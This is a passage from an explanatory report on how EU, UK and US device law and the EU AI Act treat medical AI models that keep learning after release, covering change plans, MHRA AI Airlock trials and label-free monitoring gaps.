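European device law, like US law, suits locked models best, because a manufacturer must go back to an assessor before making an important change. For all but the lowest-risk products, the assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. Two regulations apply. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that reads scans. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples from the body, including software that reads tissue slides, such as the tumour classifier.

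### Significant changes under the device regulations

For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most others, the manufacturer must report planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and the notified body decides what to assess. Neither regulation sets a numerical threshold for a significant change, such as a two-point fall in sensitivity.

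Two other MDR provisions cause problems for models that adapt. The MDR requires software to perform repeatably, but a method that normalises each batch with its own statistics can give different answers for the same scan on different days. It also requires a new device identifier when a modified algorithm changes the software's original performance. Adaptation is meant to change performance, so a manufacturer might need a new identifier for every update.

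Neither regulation mentions models that keep learning. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would let a manufacturer and a notified body agree on a change plan in advance. For now, the EU's rules on learning systems are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in all sectors.

### What the AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires a third party, called a notified body, to assess the product. The law firm King & Spalding notes that most AI devices are in a class that requires this assessment, so most are high-risk. A model that a hospital builds for its own use probably falls outside Article 6(1), because in-house devices don't need this assessment.

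Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the manufacturer did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a manufacturer declares a sensitivity of 90% and an unplanned update lowers it to 80%, the update could well be a substantial modification, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. An update that raised sensitivity to 92% probably wouldn't be. Without labels, the manufacturer can't tell whether sensitivity rose or fell, so it can't tell whether it needs a new assessment.

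Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the manufacturer determined them in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

The reference to performance is a problem for entropy minimisation, because a manufacturer can describe the update rule in advance but not its effect on accuracy at each hospital. Software that can only shift log-odds within a tested range fits the exemption better. This is one reading, and King & Spalding point out that the Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modifications, which could settle the matter.

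Article 15 also requires developers of a system that keeps learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to mitigate any feedback loops that remain. This clearly covers retraining on patient records that the model has influenced, but it's less clear whether it covers adaptation without labels. A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels is in a loop, but the images it receives next come from new patients and don't depend on its earlier answers. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the provision doesn't apply, even though the tumour classifier collapsed through this kind of self-reinforcement. The Act doesn't list which measures, such as regular resets, would be enough.

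The manufacturer tests the system. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the test data to be representative, to be as free of errors as possible, and to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. The notified body can ask for more tests, and can run its own if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. The system must also automatically keep logs that help identify substantial modifications. For an adapting model, useful logs would record which version produced each answer, but they can't be used to tell whether the answer was right.

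### How the two European regimes fit together

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is the official guidance on how the AI Act and the device regulations interact. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities. According to OpenRegulatory's commentary, also titled *MDCG 2025-6*, one assessment of a device covers both laws, but the manufacturer has to check each change against two definitions. A change can be significant under device law without being a substantial modification under the AI Act, and vice versa.

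However, the group treats changes planned in advance the same way under both laws. If the notified body assessed them during the initial conformity assessment, they are not substantial modifications under the AI Act and should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR, as RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI* reports. This gives European manufacturers something close to a US change plan. Its basis is weaker under the MDR and IVDR, because the guidance isn't binding and neither regulation contains such an exemption.

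### When the AI Act's duties start for medical devices

The duties for high-risk AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the two dates set by an amendment in 2026. Stand-alone systems in the fields named in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that fall under Article 6(1) and Section A of Annex I has until 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that medical devices are in the second group and that their previous date was 2 August 2027. The coordination group's guidance, which predates the amendment, still gives the previous date.

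A few devices may face the earlier deadline. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, may also cover some medical devices.

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already in use when the Act's duties start is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A locked model could therefore stay outside the new rules for years. For a model that adapts after every batch, a regulator would have to decide whether thousands of small updates add up to a significant design change.

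The rules could still change. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move product laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the AI Act's requirements apply only through each sector's own legislation. The final compromise exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the Act, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. For devices, the Commission can instead limit specific requirements that duplicate device law. However, the proposed revision of the device regulations would move devices to Section B. Articles 15 and 43 would then no longer apply to them directly, so lawmakers would need to write equivalent rules on learning systems into device law.

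### Change plans in the United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under 2002 rules based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulations. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and Approved Bodies do the work of notified bodies. A manufacturer must involve its Approved Body before making a significant change. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the framework for judging which changes are significant as fragmented and dated, and Approved Bodies often have to decide case by case.

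The MHRA supports change plans and has drafted regulations that would give them a legal basis. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that a manufacturer could set out the software changes it expects to make. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* says the manufacturer would not have to repeat the conformity assessment for a change within the approved plan if it had sound quality and risk management and data from the software's use. The regulations were still a draft in May and June 2026, when the MHRA surveyed manufacturers, hospitals and patients about the likely costs and benefits.

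The draft would allow change plans only for devices that an Approved Body oversees. This excludes the lowest-risk devices and general in vitro diagnostics, including some of the products that most need change plans. One excluded product is PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses slides of bowel tissue. Its manufacturer found that a newer version performed better, with the same intended purpose and risk class. The MHRA concedes that current guidance doesn't make clear whether such an update is significant. The tumour classifier might be in the same position.

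Great Britain has also had stricter monitoring rules since June 2025, which require manufacturers to collect evidence on a device's safety and performance throughout its life. But the MHRA acknowledges that the rules assume changes in performance are "discrete and detectable", with incidents usually prompting action, whereas some AI systems change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe. A model that adapts without labels can change in this way. The MHRA adds that manufacturers lack clear advice on what to monitor, how often, and which signals matter.

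### What the AI Airlock trials found

The AI Airlock is an MHRA programme in which manufacturers and regulators try out rules on real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications. The programme used three of them to explore monitoring and change plans. Good labels were difficult to obtain in all three cases, though none was a test of adaptation without labels.

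Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases. Its labels come from genetic tests, which can take a long time and are often inconclusive. Suppose a clinic sees 40 such patients a year and gets a clear genetic result for 24. If the software is right about 80% of patients, the clinic can use a year of labels to measure its accuracy only to within about 16 percentage points. A serious decline could go undetected for years, and staff would have few cases on which to check a label-free drift alarm.

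NHS Safe Summarisation uses a language model to summarise patient records. Its change plan covers new prompts, reference data, foundation models and monitoring settings. Automated measures track, among other things, how often the summaries contain invented facts or leave something out. These measures are used both to detect possible problems during use and to block any planned change that fails to meet their thresholds, which makes the plan more demanding than a drift alarm.

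Clinicians still need to calibrate the automated measures. The MHRA found that using a second language model to judge the summaries is not enough on its own. Experts at an MHRA workshop in February 2026 warned that the second model may have the same blind spots as the model it evaluates, much as the five networks in the brain-bleed study shared the commercial product's mistakes.

DeepX AI helps pharmacies assess skin lesions that may be cancerous. UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the model may work less well for some patients. The company wanted a plan that would let it retrain the model when monitoring revealed such a gap. Experts at the workshop supported the idea in principle, but did not settle whether foreign or synthetic images would be acceptable evidence. An update that improves results for one group also needs testing on the others, in case it performs worse for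 them.

DeepX AI also considered gradually reducing how often clinicians confirm the software's answers, which could make a device riskier even if the model doesn't change. Clinicians who keep checking may also become less careful as they come to trust the software, because they rarely find errors. TORTUS, another Airlock product, writes notes from consultations and achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, or about one error in 90. Airlock participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. These signals need no labels, but they measure clinicians' behaviour, so a shorter review could mean either that clinicians are checking less carefully or that the software has improved.

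TORTUS also gave a practical argument for silent trials. In simulation, one of its safeguards significantly reduced outputs outside the product's intended purpose, but it had no significant effect in live use because real users weren't attempting the manipulation it guarded against. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings.

Octopath, software that reads tissue slides, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. Molecular staining suggested that many of the extra cells were real and missing from the pathologists' labels. Suppose pathologists mark 100 cells and the software finds those plus 32 more. Even if all 132 are real, its positive predictive value measured against the pathologists' labels is only 76% (100/132). A retrained version that found only the pathologists' 100 would score 100% but miss 32 real cells.

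Octopath's sensitivity, about 91%, also varied from week to week. Its developers attributed this to changes in the patients, but chance may explain part of it. With 50 positive cases a week, sensitivity would usually range from about 83% to 99% even without any real change. A monitor that reacted to every weekly fall would often prompt unnecessary updates.

### The limits of a UK change plan

The workshop conclusions in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* are not MHRA policy, but they suggest how strict future guidance could be. Participants thought that changes nobody can adequately monitor should not be eligible for a plan, but they did not define adequate monitoring. If it means measuring accuracy on recent labelled cases, ordinary test-time adaptation would be ineligible, but if a drift detector is enough, a manufacturer could include in its plan a model that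 fails silently.

Participants also worried that a continuously training model might constantly undergo significant changes. They agreed that a plan should track the combined effect of successive updates, since many small changes can turn a device into a different product. But replacing an outdated benchmark changes the reference point for judging those updates. Running the old and new benchmarks together for a while would show how much of an apparent improvement comes from the new benchmark.

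A plan should also state when staff have to return to an earlier version and how the manufacturer will tell users. Participants pointed out that going back to working without AI may be unrealistic once a hospital has reorganised its staff around the software. This makes collapse more harmful, because switching off the model to stop its faulty answers may also disrupt care.

### The National Commission's recommendations

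In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the recommendations include continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, and staged authorisation. Under staged authorisation, new models would first be used under close supervision and would gain fuller authorisation once they had proved safe.

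The Commission considers timely updates part of keeping a model safe and argues that the current framework makes them difficult. It wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It also recommends more regular performance reports, a process for reporting a loss of accuracy, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Contracts would set out the manufacturer's and the hospital's duties, so that frontline staff aren't solely responsible for monitoring.

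Staged authorisation would work better for a locked model than for an adapting one, because an adapting model would keep changing after the extra supervision ended. The MHRA would need to require either that the model stop adapting at full authorisation or that labelling continue.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Any new legal duties will depend on the regulations and guidance that follow, since acceptance alone creates none. The MHRA's strategy to 2030 also includes a new centre for AI and digital health and wider recognition of decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA.

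### International principles

Health Canada, the UK's MHRA and the US FDA jointly published principles for change plans in 2023. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent, and cover the device's whole life. The principles favour adaptation within tested limits over open-ended learning, but they include no method for judging a change without labels. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national authorities coordinate their rules, has also consulted on what change plans should contain.

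### Three questions compared

| | May a device change itself? | Who tests the change, and on what data? | What monitoring is required without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if the initial assessment covered the changes and their effect on performance | The manufacturer, on data representative of the intended setting; the notified body can run further tests | Continuous collection of performance data; no label-free method specified |
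| United Kingdom | Draft rules would allow changes within an approved plan for some devices, without settling how far this covers continuous learning | The manufacturer, against criteria agreed with the Approved Body; detailed guidance on data still to come | A surveillance plan; no label-free method specified |
| United States | Possibly, under an authorised plan; the FDA will consider automatic updates | The manufacturer, on labelled cases kept from the developers | Monitoring as the plan or device type requires; no label-free method specified |

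The EU has the clearest legal provision for systems that keep learning, while the FDA gives more detail on how to test them. A manufacturer selling an adapting model in both markets would have to state the range of performance in advance for the EU and show that each change works on independent labelled cases for the United States. Freezing an adapted copy and testing it before release is the easiest way to meet both requirements. It would also fit the UK's draft rules, if the device is eligible for a plan.

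All three systems leave a gap in monitoring. A manufacturer could meet regulators' request for continuous data collection by tracking flags, image features and incident reports, and still miss a failure as large as the halved sensitivity in the screening example. EU device law requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant rise in incidents, but a missed cancer becomes an incident only after someone discovers it and connects it with the software. Regulators could close the gap by requiring manufacturers to label a random sample of recent cases, including patients the model cleared, and by specifying the smallest loss of sensitivity the sample must be able to detect.
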